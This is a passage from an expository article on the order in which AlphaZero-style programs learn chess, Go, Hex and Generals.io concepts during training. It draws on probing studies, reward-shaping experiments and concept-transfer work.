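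For yes-or-no concepts, the score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, so a probe that is right 75% of the time scores 0.5. For other concepts, the score is the share of the concept's variation that the probe predicts. Repeating the procedure for every block of every saved network shows when in training and how deep in the network a concept becomes readable.

A probe might succeed because the concept is obvious from the board, even without training. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to the raw input and to the untrained network. For many concepts, both sets of probes scored poorly, and scores stayed low at every depth until about 32,000 steps, or 3% of the way through training. After that point in training, scores rose quickly from block to block over the first ten or so blocks, then levelled off. The later blocks were presumably choosing moves or computing things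 that were not on the list of concepts.

### Piece values from results alone

A probe can find material in the network's activity even if material makes no difference to the evaluation. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis, which tried to predict the output of the value network from the concepts. The first version used only the pieces on the board:

$$\hat v=\tanh\big(w_P d_P+w_N d_N+w_B d_B+w_R d_R+w_Q d_Q+b\big)$$

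Each *d* is the difference between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens, and *b* is a constant. The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, the range of the value network. If a pawn had a weight of 0.1 and a queen 0.9 (invented figures), the predicted value would be 0.10 with an extra pawn and 0.72 with an extra queen. Dividing every weight by the pawn's gives each piece's value in pawns, so the queen in this example is worth 9.

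Averaged over three training runs from different random starts, the weights had come close to the usual piece values after 128,000 training steps. AlphaZero learned roughly these values without any reward for taking a piece, whereas Samuel had to set the value of a king in his checkers program by hand.

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had already estimated piece values by a similar method in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, using 10,000 fast games that AlphaZero played against itself. They did this for ordinary chess and for nine variants that each changed one rule, such as letting pawns move sideways, and the values differed between variants. A piece's value in these programs therefore depends on what it contributes to winning under the rules being played.

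One of the variants let players capture their own pieces. AlphaZero did so in 52.5% of games, and 86.9% of the pieces it captured this way were pawns, while about 1% were queens. Tomašev and colleagues explain that the queen captures were mostly unnecessary and happened in winning positions, where AlphaZero had no incentive to win quickly. A person who had learned that a queen is worth 9 points would be unlikely to do this, even in a won game.

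### Material first, king safety later

In the second version of the analysis, McGrath and colleagues replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish's broader concepts: material, space, mobility, king safety, threats and imbalance. Space is roughly the room a side has behind its own pawns, and imbalance corrects the material count for particular combinations of pieces. They scaled the concepts to vary by similar amounts so that their weights could be compared.

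| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No concept helps to predict the value, and the policy network rates all first moves about equally |
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to help |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to help a little |
| 10,000–30,000 | The network learns most of what it will learn about the importance of material |
| 25,000–60,000 | Standard opening moves take over |
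| From 32,000 | The weights of king safety, threats and mobility increase substantially |
| 128,000 | Piece values are close to the usual ones |

Imbalance briefly received a small weight at 32,000 steps and then went back to about zero.

This order is close to the one in chess manuals. However, the weights can mislead, because a player with more pieces usually also has more mobility and more threats. When concepts overlap like this, the fitted weight for one can include part of the effect of another. An early weight for material means that material alone predicted the value network's output well, not that the network had learned nothing else.

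McGrath and colleagues averaged these weights over the same three runs and also published the full set of probe results for a second run, so the order does not depend on a single run.

### A burst of opening knowledge

The most popular first move in chess history is 1. e4, which moves the pawn in front of White's king two squares. The usual alternative, 1. d4, does the same with the pawn in front of the queen. For its first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero's policy network spread its probability almost evenly over all 20 legal first moves. It then came to favor 1. e4 and 1. d4 within about 30,000 steps, and most of the increase in 1. e4's probability took 10,000 steps, or 1% of training.

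Its replies to 1. e4 changed in the same way. Four of Black's 20 possible replies are much more respected than the rest. Together they began with 20% of the probability, as expected if all replies were equally likely, and had 80% by about 60,000 training steps. The network also tried 2. d4 after 1. e4 e5 and dropped it almost as quickly, in favour of developing a knight.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed a basic grasp of material and mobility before it could recognise a good opening. The only evidence for this is that the burst began as the material weight was settling and while mobility was still gaining importance. The two abilities could also result from a general improvement in the network, and no experiment held one back to see whether the other still developed.

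Human first moves became more varied over the centuries, while AlphaZero's became less varied during training. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety by entropy, which is 4.32 bits if all 20 first moves are equally likely. AlphaZero's entropy fell to 2.86 bits by the end of training, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. In recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, it was only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone played 1. e4. By the end of the twentieth century, top players had reached 1.87 bits, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves.

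AlphaZero therefore started with every move and narrowed its choices, while people started with one and added others. McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero does not precisely repeat human history, and leave the reason open. They note that the historical record collects the knowledge of many fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's record covers one changing strategy from its beginner stage. The players in the earliest recorded human games already knew the value of a queen, so a fairer comparison might start AlphaZero's history at around 60,000 training steps.

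The training runs also differed from one another. In the Ruy Lopez opening, White attacks a knight with a bishop on the third move. Black's two main replies are the Berlin defence, which is a knight move, and 3... a6, a pawn move that challenges the bishop. Many experts now consider the two replies equally good.

| Training run | Berlin defence (3... Nf6) | 3... a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
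| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Two of the four runs strongly preferred one answer, and the other two strongly preferred the other. In 2020 Tomašev and colleagues had reported that AlphaZero strongly preferred the Berlin, and compared this to the human consensus that the defence is solid. The four runs suggest that part of that agreement was luck. The order in which basic ideas appear seems to vary much less between runs than the choice between two good openings, which can depend on the random start.

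### Kramnik on four checkpoints

Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps of a single training run, before he had seen the study's other results. Each version was to play the next one 100 times. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games. The 64,000-step version won 79 games against the 32,000-step version, drew 20 and lost one. The paper reports 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for the 128,000-step version against the 64,000-step version, which add up to only 80 games.

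According to Kramnik, the 16,000-step version valued pieces crudely. It misjudged material in complicated positions, lost pieces in bad exchanges, and lost the games as a result. The 32,000-step version judged material well and exploited these mistakes.

The next difference was king safety. The 32,000-step version underestimated attacks on its king, including those for which its opponent had made long-term sacrifices of pieces. It also overestimated its own attacks and ended up in lost positions. Kramnik thought the 64,000-step version was somewhat stronger in every other respect too.

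Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the program learned to tell which attacks would work. The 128,000-step version sometimes accepted material that its opponent sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the extra pieces. Kramnik saw less difference in endgames and quiet positional play.

His account agrees with the weights from the value network in putting material first, then the concepts that justify giving some of it up. The evidence is partly independent because he worked from the games, not the probes. However, it covers only the first eighth of training in one run, and games between neighbouring versions draw attention to whichever skill decided them.

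### Why material comes first

Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, repeated the probing on small boards, for which a university group had enough computing power. They trained one program on a 4 by 5 board for 100 rounds of 250 games and another on a 6 by 6 board for 400 rounds of 500 games. They took the test positions from games between their saved programs, since no archive of human games exists for such boards.

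The program on the smaller board first learned to represent whether it had a large lead in material. It could represent a threat to the opponent's queen after about 30 rounds, and a threat of immediate checkmate, the only one of the three that would decide the game, after about 50.

Hammersborg and Strümke explain this by how weak programs win. When both sides play almost at random, checkmate happens by accident, and the side with more pieces is more likely to deliver it because it controls more squares. The queen controls the most squares of any piece, so whether it is about to be captured also helps to predict the winner. AlphaGo Zero probably played greedily for captures early in training for a similar reason. The link between controlled squares and winning may also explain why space, another rough measure of controlled squares, received a weight as early as material did in the full game.

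The explanation is plausible, but Hammersborg and Strümke did not test it, for instance by counting how often the side with more pieces won in the earliest games. Results on the larger board were also harder to interpret, because probes could detect material and mate threats in the network before any training. Hammersborg and Strümke attributed this to the network's greater size and to its shortcuts between layers, which pass the board through almost unchanged. The early appearance of material in that run is therefore not evidence of learning.

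The small program never learned a clear representation of being in check. It still eventually drew almost every game, and a complete search of the game had shown that perfect play leads to a draw. A program can evidently play well without a compact representation of a concept that every beginner needs.

### Readable and used

A high probe score means that a simple calculation can recover the concept from the network's activity, but the network may not use it. In the chess study, probes could recover imbalance from the early blocks but not from the last one, and it had almost no weight in the value network's output. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs detect correlation, not causation.

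A low or falling score is also ambiguous, because a probe measures agreement with a human-written function, and a network's score can fall when its evaluation becomes better than that function. The probe for Stockfish's threats score improved during training and then got worse as AlphaZero became stronger. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from the later blocks. AlphaZero surely still represented the value of a rook, but its evaluation had probably moved away from Stockfish's formula, for example by counting a trapped rook as less than a free one.

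The errors of one probe support this reading. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 of those where it rated White too highly, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for this, because Stockfish keeps searching until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through one, so its network has to look slightly ahead. The probe's output differed from Stockfish's score because the network contained information that the score left out.

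The choice of concepts also limits the study. Most of the concepts became readable in the first half of the network, and the list explains little of what the second half does. McGrath and colleagues also split the network's activity into recurring patterns without naming any concepts in advance, but could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. A follow-up, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, argues that searching a machine for human concepts can reveal only concepts that people and the machine share. It looks instead for concepts that only AlphaZero has.

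The list would therefore have missed any early idea that humans had not named. The claim that AlphaZero learned material first means that it learned material before the other concepts the researchers tested.

### Hex, a game without material

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite edges and wins by joining them with an unbroken chain of stones. Stones are never moved or captured, and a draw is impossible. Hex has no score or material to serve as an intermediate goal.

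Most concepts that Hex players use concern connection. In a *bridge*, for example, two stones of the same color do not touch but share two empty neighboring cells. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the owner can take the other, so the stones are effectively connected.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation beyond Task Performance*, looked for concepts of this kind in an AlphaZero program for Hex. They used probes along with behavioural tests, which check whether the program plays as though it understands a concept. A test for the bridge, for example, might have the opponent take one of the two cells and check whether the program takes the other. Using both methods addresses the main weakness of probing, which is that a concept may be readable in the network but have no effect on its moves.

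Their main finding on timing was that the search discovered concepts before the network learned to encode them. The training loop makes this order likely, because the network learns by copying the search.

So a program can learn a concept at two different times, first with its search and later in the network alone. McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero's network without the search, so the training steps they report for each concept may be somewhat later than when the whole program learned it. Most descriptions of AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero during training come from play with the search switched on, so dates from the two kinds of study don't match well.

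Lovering and colleagues also found that the final layers best encoded concepts about short-term planning near the end of the game, while the middle layers best encoded long-term planning. Some results in chess were similar. In AlphaZero, the score for detecting a threat of checkmate kept rising through the whole depth of the network. Hammersborg and Strümke expected a concept such as being in check to appear near the output, because it immediately restricts which moves are legal. However, a concept that appears in the last layers is not necessarily learned last in training. Lovering and colleagues present their patterns as hypotheses about how such programs learn in general, which would need to be confirmed in other games.

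### Later studies of chess networks

Much of the later work compares the layers of one finished network instead of its stages of training. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that human concepts fade in the deeper layers of a chess network. The result held for three kinds of probe, including a small neural network that could use all of a layer's activity, so the fading is unlikely to come only from the limits of a linear probe.

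*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) comes closer to testing whether the network uses the concepts. It measures which of Stockfish 8's concepts would improve under the moves each layer favors, rather than reading concepts from the network's activity. These preferences changed a lot across the early layers, then held steady for most concepts between layers 6 and 10, where playing strength also levelled off.

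Two studies used networks that imitate human players and take a skill rating as an input, so the researchers could change the level of play without any training. *Playing Dumb* (2026) tracks 172 yes-or-no concepts across skill settings. Of these, 128 record which side controls which squares, and 40 cover tactics and pawn or piece structure, following McGrath and colleagues' list. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) compares how much the network relies on its layers at different ratings. Both can show how a network represents the difference between weak and strong players, but a network that imitates a beginner is not itself at a beginner's stage of learning.

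The second paper also cites a finding, missing from the broad timeline, that AlphaZero represented the bishop pair most clearly very late in training, in its middle to late layers. Counting bishops is trivial, but having both is a small advantage that matters mainly in certain positions, so knowing whether a player has both adds little to a beginner's prediction of who will win.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) follows a network through training. The network had to learn the rules as well as the strategy, unlike AlphaZero, whose search considers only legal moves. It first learned to move its own side's pieces, then to produce one legal move in a position, and later to recognise all the legal moves. At each stage it managed familiar kinds of position before unfamiliar ones. Most of the change came within the first million training steps.

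Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found a more general pattern in programs trained by AlphaZero's method. The programs reduced their errors on positions in order of frequency, starting with the most common. In most board games these are the early positions, because every game starts from the same position and then branches. The programs improved on these positions first even though they are the hardest to evaluate.

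This need not conflict with AlphaZero's late burst of opening knowledge, because the two studies measured different things. Neumann and Gros measured errors on individual positions, while McGrath and colleagues measured the general weight of ideas such as material, which apply to nearly every position in a game. A network can learn such ideas from all of its training data, however rare each position is.

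Neumann and Gros also studied cases where larger networks played worse than smaller ones. This tended to happen where endgame positions were unusually common in the data. They found evidence that training shifted the larger networks toward these less important positions and made them worse at the early ones. How often a position comes up can therefore change what a program learns, even if the reward for winning stays the same.

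## Whether the objective sets the learning order

How often positions appear can also affect what a program learns, so the objective may not be the reason it learns an idea late. Three claims about training only on game outcomes need separate tests: that it delays the ideas human beginners learn early, that it changes their order, and that it leaves the early order much as it is in people. All three could be true of one program, because they could hold for different ideas.

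Whether a program learns an idea late depends on whether we measure progress by games played or by playing strength. By games played, programs trained only on game outcomes learn everything late. AlphaGo Zero was capturing greedily after about 200,000 games, which a child does after one lesson. But that gap reflects the whole method, including the random start and the lack of a teacher, so it does not measure the effect of the objective. By playing strength, these programs learn captures early and ladders late, since ELF OpenGo's prototype beat top professionals while it still misread ladders.

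KataGo trained more slowly without its ownership and score targets, but every idea may have taken proportionally longer, which would leave their order unchanged. Showing that the objective changes the order would require two runs that differ only in the objective and learn two ideas in opposite orders. Nobody seems to have published such a pair of runs for Go or chess.

### Why captures and material come first

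AlphaGo Zero received no reward for its early captures, nor did AlphaZero for its early grasp of material. McGrath and colleagues stress that nothing in AlphaZero's objective encouraged human-like play.

The value network learns whatever reduces its error in predicting the winner. How much an idea can reduce that error depends on how often the idea applies and how much it changes the chance of winning. Let *q* be the share of positions that have some feature, and *d* the difference that the feature makes to the win probability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the feature explains this much of the variance in results:

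$$q(1-q)\,d^2$$

Nearly random players lose pieces and stones all the time, so one side usually has more than the other. Suppose the player to move has such a lead in half of all positions, and that it raises the win probability by 20 percentage points. The lead then explains 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 of the variance in game outcomes, which is 4% of the total variance of 0.25 in an even game. Now suppose a second feature is present in only 2% of positions but shifts the win probability by 30 points. It explains about 0.0018, or 0.7% of the total. The lead explains nearly six times as much variance because it is far more common, even though its effect on the win probability is smaller.

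The same quantity gives a rough idea of how soon a learner could detect each feature. If it takes one position from each game, the difference in win rate reaches two standard errors after about 100 games for the common feature and about 570 for the rare one. (All these figures are invented. The only thing taken from the programs is that early games contain many captures.)

Neumann and Gros applied AlphaZero's method to four simpler games (Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers) and ranked positions by how often they occurred. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of the *n*th most common position was roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α, with α between 0.8 and 1.0, a pattern known as Zipf's law. If α is 1, the hundredth most common position occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one.

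Games of random moves produced a similar curve, so the curve seems to come from how games branch rather than from the players' goals. Training a program on points would presumably produce the same kind of distribution.

In Connect Four, the common positions that the networks learned best were also the hardest for a solver that computes the true results. The solver took much less time as positions became rarer, because rare positions mostly come late in the game and have fewer continuations left.

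This supports frequency as a cause of learning order, but Neumann and Gros acknowledge that positions are only a stand-in for ideas here. An idea such as a lead in pieces applies to a vast number of positions, each of which may occur only once. The ranking in their Oware analysis left out positions that occurred only once, which were most of the positions the program encountered in training.

The claim that the early order resembles the human one looks fairly sound for captures and material, and frequency offers an explanation that doesn't involve imitating people. But the early human order depends partly on the teacher. AlphaGo Zero's move from captures to territory matches Yasuda's classes for children but not Cho Chikun's book, which starts with territory.

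Training on points would probably have taught captures first too, since losing stones lowers the margin as well as the chance of winning. The two objectives could lead to different learning orders for ideas that rarely apply but are worth many points. The following example compares two invented ideas, assuming that the final margin in an even game follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 points.

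| Idea | Share of positions | Points gained | Variance explained, margin | Variance explained, result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and common | 50% | 5 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Large and rare | 1% | 40 | 3.8% | 0.9% |

A network that learns from the margin has more to gain from the rare idea, while one that learns only from results has slightly more to gain from the common idea, because results don't record the size of the swing. Gaining forty points raises the win probability from 50% to 98%, and another forty would add almost nothing.

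Replacing the margin with the result as the objective would not change the learning order among ideas worth only a few points each, because it cuts the share of variance that each idea explains by the same proportion, about 36%.

A ladder that fails across the whole board is a rare, large loss. By this arithmetic, training only on the game's outcome could be part of why networks learn ladders late, but it would have almost no effect on when they learn captures. The arithmetic covers only how much a network could gain from an idea, and the network must also be able to represent that idea.

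### Four possible causes of late ladders

Ladders in Go are the best-known example of an idea that people learn early and programs trained only on game outcomes learn late. There are at least four possible causes, and each would probably need a different remedy.

| Cause | Change that should bring ladders forward |
|---|---|
| Network design | Layers that connect distant points directly |
| Search depth | More playouts per move during training |
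| Rarity | More training games that start from ladder positions |
| Objective | Training on the margin or ownership as well as the result |

The best evidence is for the effect of network design on the learning order, because Ju and colleagues changed the design while keeping the training games and the goal the same. David Wu's small convolutional networks learned ladders easily from direct labels, so the design seems to matter mainly when a network learns from indirect signals, such as the next move in a game.

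More playouts generally reduced ELF OpenGo's ladder mistakes, but Tian and colleagues tested this only on saved networks. The remedy in the table would require training a second program with the deeper search, which they did not do. The policy network should learn to handle ladders from a search that follows them to the end.

The Hex study gives some support to that route, because the search learned concepts before the network did, although Lovering and colleagues note that this order "need not have been the case". The program began to improve on the tests about halfway through training. The network could act on information about the bridge pattern from about 60% of the way through, though it contained that information earlier.

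If a network learned one rule for all ladders, rarity would be a weak explanation, because a feature of 2% of positions takes a few hundred games to detect, and AlphaGo Zero and its successors played millions. Rarity is a stronger explanation if the network has to learn each kind of ladder separately, as Tian and colleagues suspected. If the 2% were split evenly among 2,700 combinations of corner, length and breaking stone, each would need about 1.5 million games at the same effect of 30 points. The earliest Leela Zero network in xela's test had trained on about that many games and misread a working ladder. The figures are invented, so the match is a coincidence, but the example shows how rarity and network design could work together.

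Several experiments change which positions a program learns from. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) does so while keeping the reward for winning. It measures a position's *regret* as the average squared gap between the search's evaluation and the final result, from that position to the end of the game:

$$R(s_t)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\big(V(s_i)-z\big)^2$$

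High-regret positions are rare because the program evaluates most positions well. Starting some self-play games from them made the program 77 Elo points stronger on average than ordinary AlphaZero training did in 9 by 9 Go, 10 by 10 Othello and 11 by 11 Hex, enough to win about 61% of games against the ordinary version. Continuing to train a strong 9 by 9 Go network with the new method raised its win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%, while continuing with the ordinary method did not improve it.

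The same paper describes earlier work by Björnsson, who started self-play near the end of the game and gradually moved the starting point back towards the opening. This sped up learning, mostly in the early phases. None of these experiments tracked individual ideas, but they show that the choice of positions matters a great deal even when the objective stays the same.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) came closer to teaching a single idea in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They trained an early version of AlphaZero to match the finished program's move probabilities on positions that all illustrated one concept found in the finished program. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, reports that 50 passes through a small set of examples brought the early version to a level on new positions that self-play would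 have needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach.

An early network could therefore learn some late ideas much sooner, so those ideas were not simply beyond its capacity. But unlike a network in self-play, the student was shown the right positions and learned from a strong player's moves instead of game results. The researchers also chose only concepts that it could learn. The experiment doesn't show whether the rarity of those positions or the indirect signal from game results held self-play back.

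Rare patterns also cause trouble under different objectives. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a program trained by a variant of AlphaZero's method to make a group safe in as few moves as possible. One problem required a rare technique in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures back in the space they leave. At a key point, the network gave the correct move a probability of 13% and a slower move 24%. One version of the solver used roughly 300,000 of its 373,000 search steps on the slower move. The network's small size, five residual blocks, may have contributed.

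There is hardly any direct evidence on whether the objective affects when a network learns ladders. KataGo's ablations compared playing strength, not when networks learned individual ideas. A useful ablation would remove the ladder inputs from two training runs, remove the ownership and score targets from one of them, and test every saved network on the same ladders.

The programs that trained on the score do not show whether the objective sets the learning order, because they differed from their rivals in more than the objective. Even in the closest comparison, between Leela Zero Score and SAI, SAI also learned from extra games at unusual komi. Leela Zero Score played on a 9 by 9 board, where a ladder reaches the edge after a few steps, so it could not have shown whether training on points helps with long ladders.

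Networks trained only on game outcomes therefore learn ladders at a different point in the learning order than humans do. The evidence that the objective caused this difference is much weaker than the evidence that network design did.

### An experiment that changed only the reward

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players move armies across a grid and see only the area around their own land. A player wins by capturing the enemy's base, called the general. Land and army size do not directly decide the result, but land produces troops and larger armies win fights, so both are natural intermediate goals.

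Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight copies of one agent by self-play, without a tree search. Four learned only from winning and losing. The other four also got a shaping reward based on this potential:

$$\Phi=0.3\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(a/a')}{\log 1.6}\right)+0.3\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(l/l')}{\log 1.3}\right)$$

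Here *a* and *l* are the player's army and land, *a*′ and *l*′ are the opponent's, and "clip" keeps each fraction between −1 and 1. A player with 30% more land and 60% more army than the opponent has the maximum potential of 0.6, while a win is worth 1. The potential returns to zero at the end of the game, so by Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem the best way to play is the same for both groups.

| Training iterations | Shaped runs compared with win/loss runs |
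|---|---|
| Up to 1,500 | Behind on average |
| 2,500 to 6,000 | Ahead in all four pairs |
| 5,000 | Ahead by 149 Elo, winning 75% of direct games |
| 10,000 | Ahead by 93 Elo, winning 65% of direct games |

At the end of training, two of the four pairs were level, and in the other two the shaped run still led by 152 and 219 points. Straka and colleagues suspect that the lead would keep shrinking with more training. Their main agent, which trained on about ten times as much play and was rewarded only for wins and losses, beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

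This experiment is the best support for the claim that outcome-only training delays learning, but it measured only playing strength. Nobody checked when either group began to value territory, so the experiment can't show whether the shaped runs learned that idea first or learned everything somewhat sooner. The shaped runs also started slowly, which shows that a sensible intermediate reward doesn't always help immediately.

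The delay may be larger in Generals.io than it would be in Go. Random players in Go always produce a winner, at least when the komi rules out draws. Random players in Generals.io rarely find the enemy base, so a win/loss program would learn nothing from most early games. Straka and colleagues therefore had to start both groups with the bases two to six steps apart and widen the distance in stages as the programs improved.

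Two of the researchers had built an earlier agent for the same game, which seemed to show that shaping was essential. Without it, self-play settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit, and the shaped version won 71.9% of its games against the unshaped one. The later agent avoided this failure without shaping, so the win/loss reward alone cannot have caused it. The later agent also had a different network, a different training method and far more computing power.

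### Ideas that end up different

If outcome-only training only delayed human ideas, a finished program should play according to them. AlphaZero departs from some of the ideas it learned first. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in it by comparing the line of play that its search preferred with worse lines from the same position. They sought a direction *v* in the network's activity *z* that satisfied

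$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every step } t$$

where + marks the preferred line and − a worse one. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights keeps *v* sparse. They kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn, and that AlphaZero's games represented better than human games did. They took positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, in order to find ideas that came late in training.

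In one example, a White bishop provokes Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, then retreats. White later gives up the queen for only a bishop and a knight, and continues developing the other pieces with no immediate return. The sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn has advanced, but loses otherwise. In another example, AlphaZero advances a pawn that shelters its own king and offers it to gain space. Both plans go against the usual priority of material and king safety, which AlphaZero had learned early in training.

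To test whether people could learn these concepts, the researchers had four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solve a set of puzzles, study AlphaZero's solutions, and then try new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

After the lesson, the grandmasters together chose AlphaZero's move on 47% of the puzzles, up from 25%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The sample is very small, the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. It does suggest that calculating power alone doesn't explain the differences between the grandmasters' play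 and AlphaZero's, since the grandmasters did not calculate any faster after the lesson.

Schut and colleagues only speculate about the cause. They suggest that people have fixed ideas about which concepts apply to a position, while AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also suggest that aims matter, since AlphaZero trains to play as well as possible, while people may try to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, such as tiredness or lack of time.

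Either explanation could be right, since the study did not compare AlphaZero with a version rewarded for material. Material could also have dominated an early phase of training even though the finished program emphasizes it less. Strong human players also come to emphasize material less as they improve, though the change is less complete.

Shih and colleagues offer a clearer case of an objective shaping a program's choice of moves. Their program won its training games by making a group safe quickly, regardless of territory. In a problem from a book by Cho Chikun, one of the solvers saved the group by sacrificing two stones and living in a small area. Cho had marked that move as a failure because another move lives with more territory. Both moves make the group safe, so the training objective did not favor the one a human player would choose. Rewarding an intermediate goal can therefore also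 produce slack moves.

When a Go program judges a position differently from people, the program is sometimes wrong. Superhuman programs have misjudged large ring-shaped groups so badly that much weaker players could exploit the mistake to beat them. KataGo has this weakness even though it did not train on outcomes alone. Its ownership target covers every point of such a group, so a lack of information about points, which might explain a slack move, cannot explain this error.
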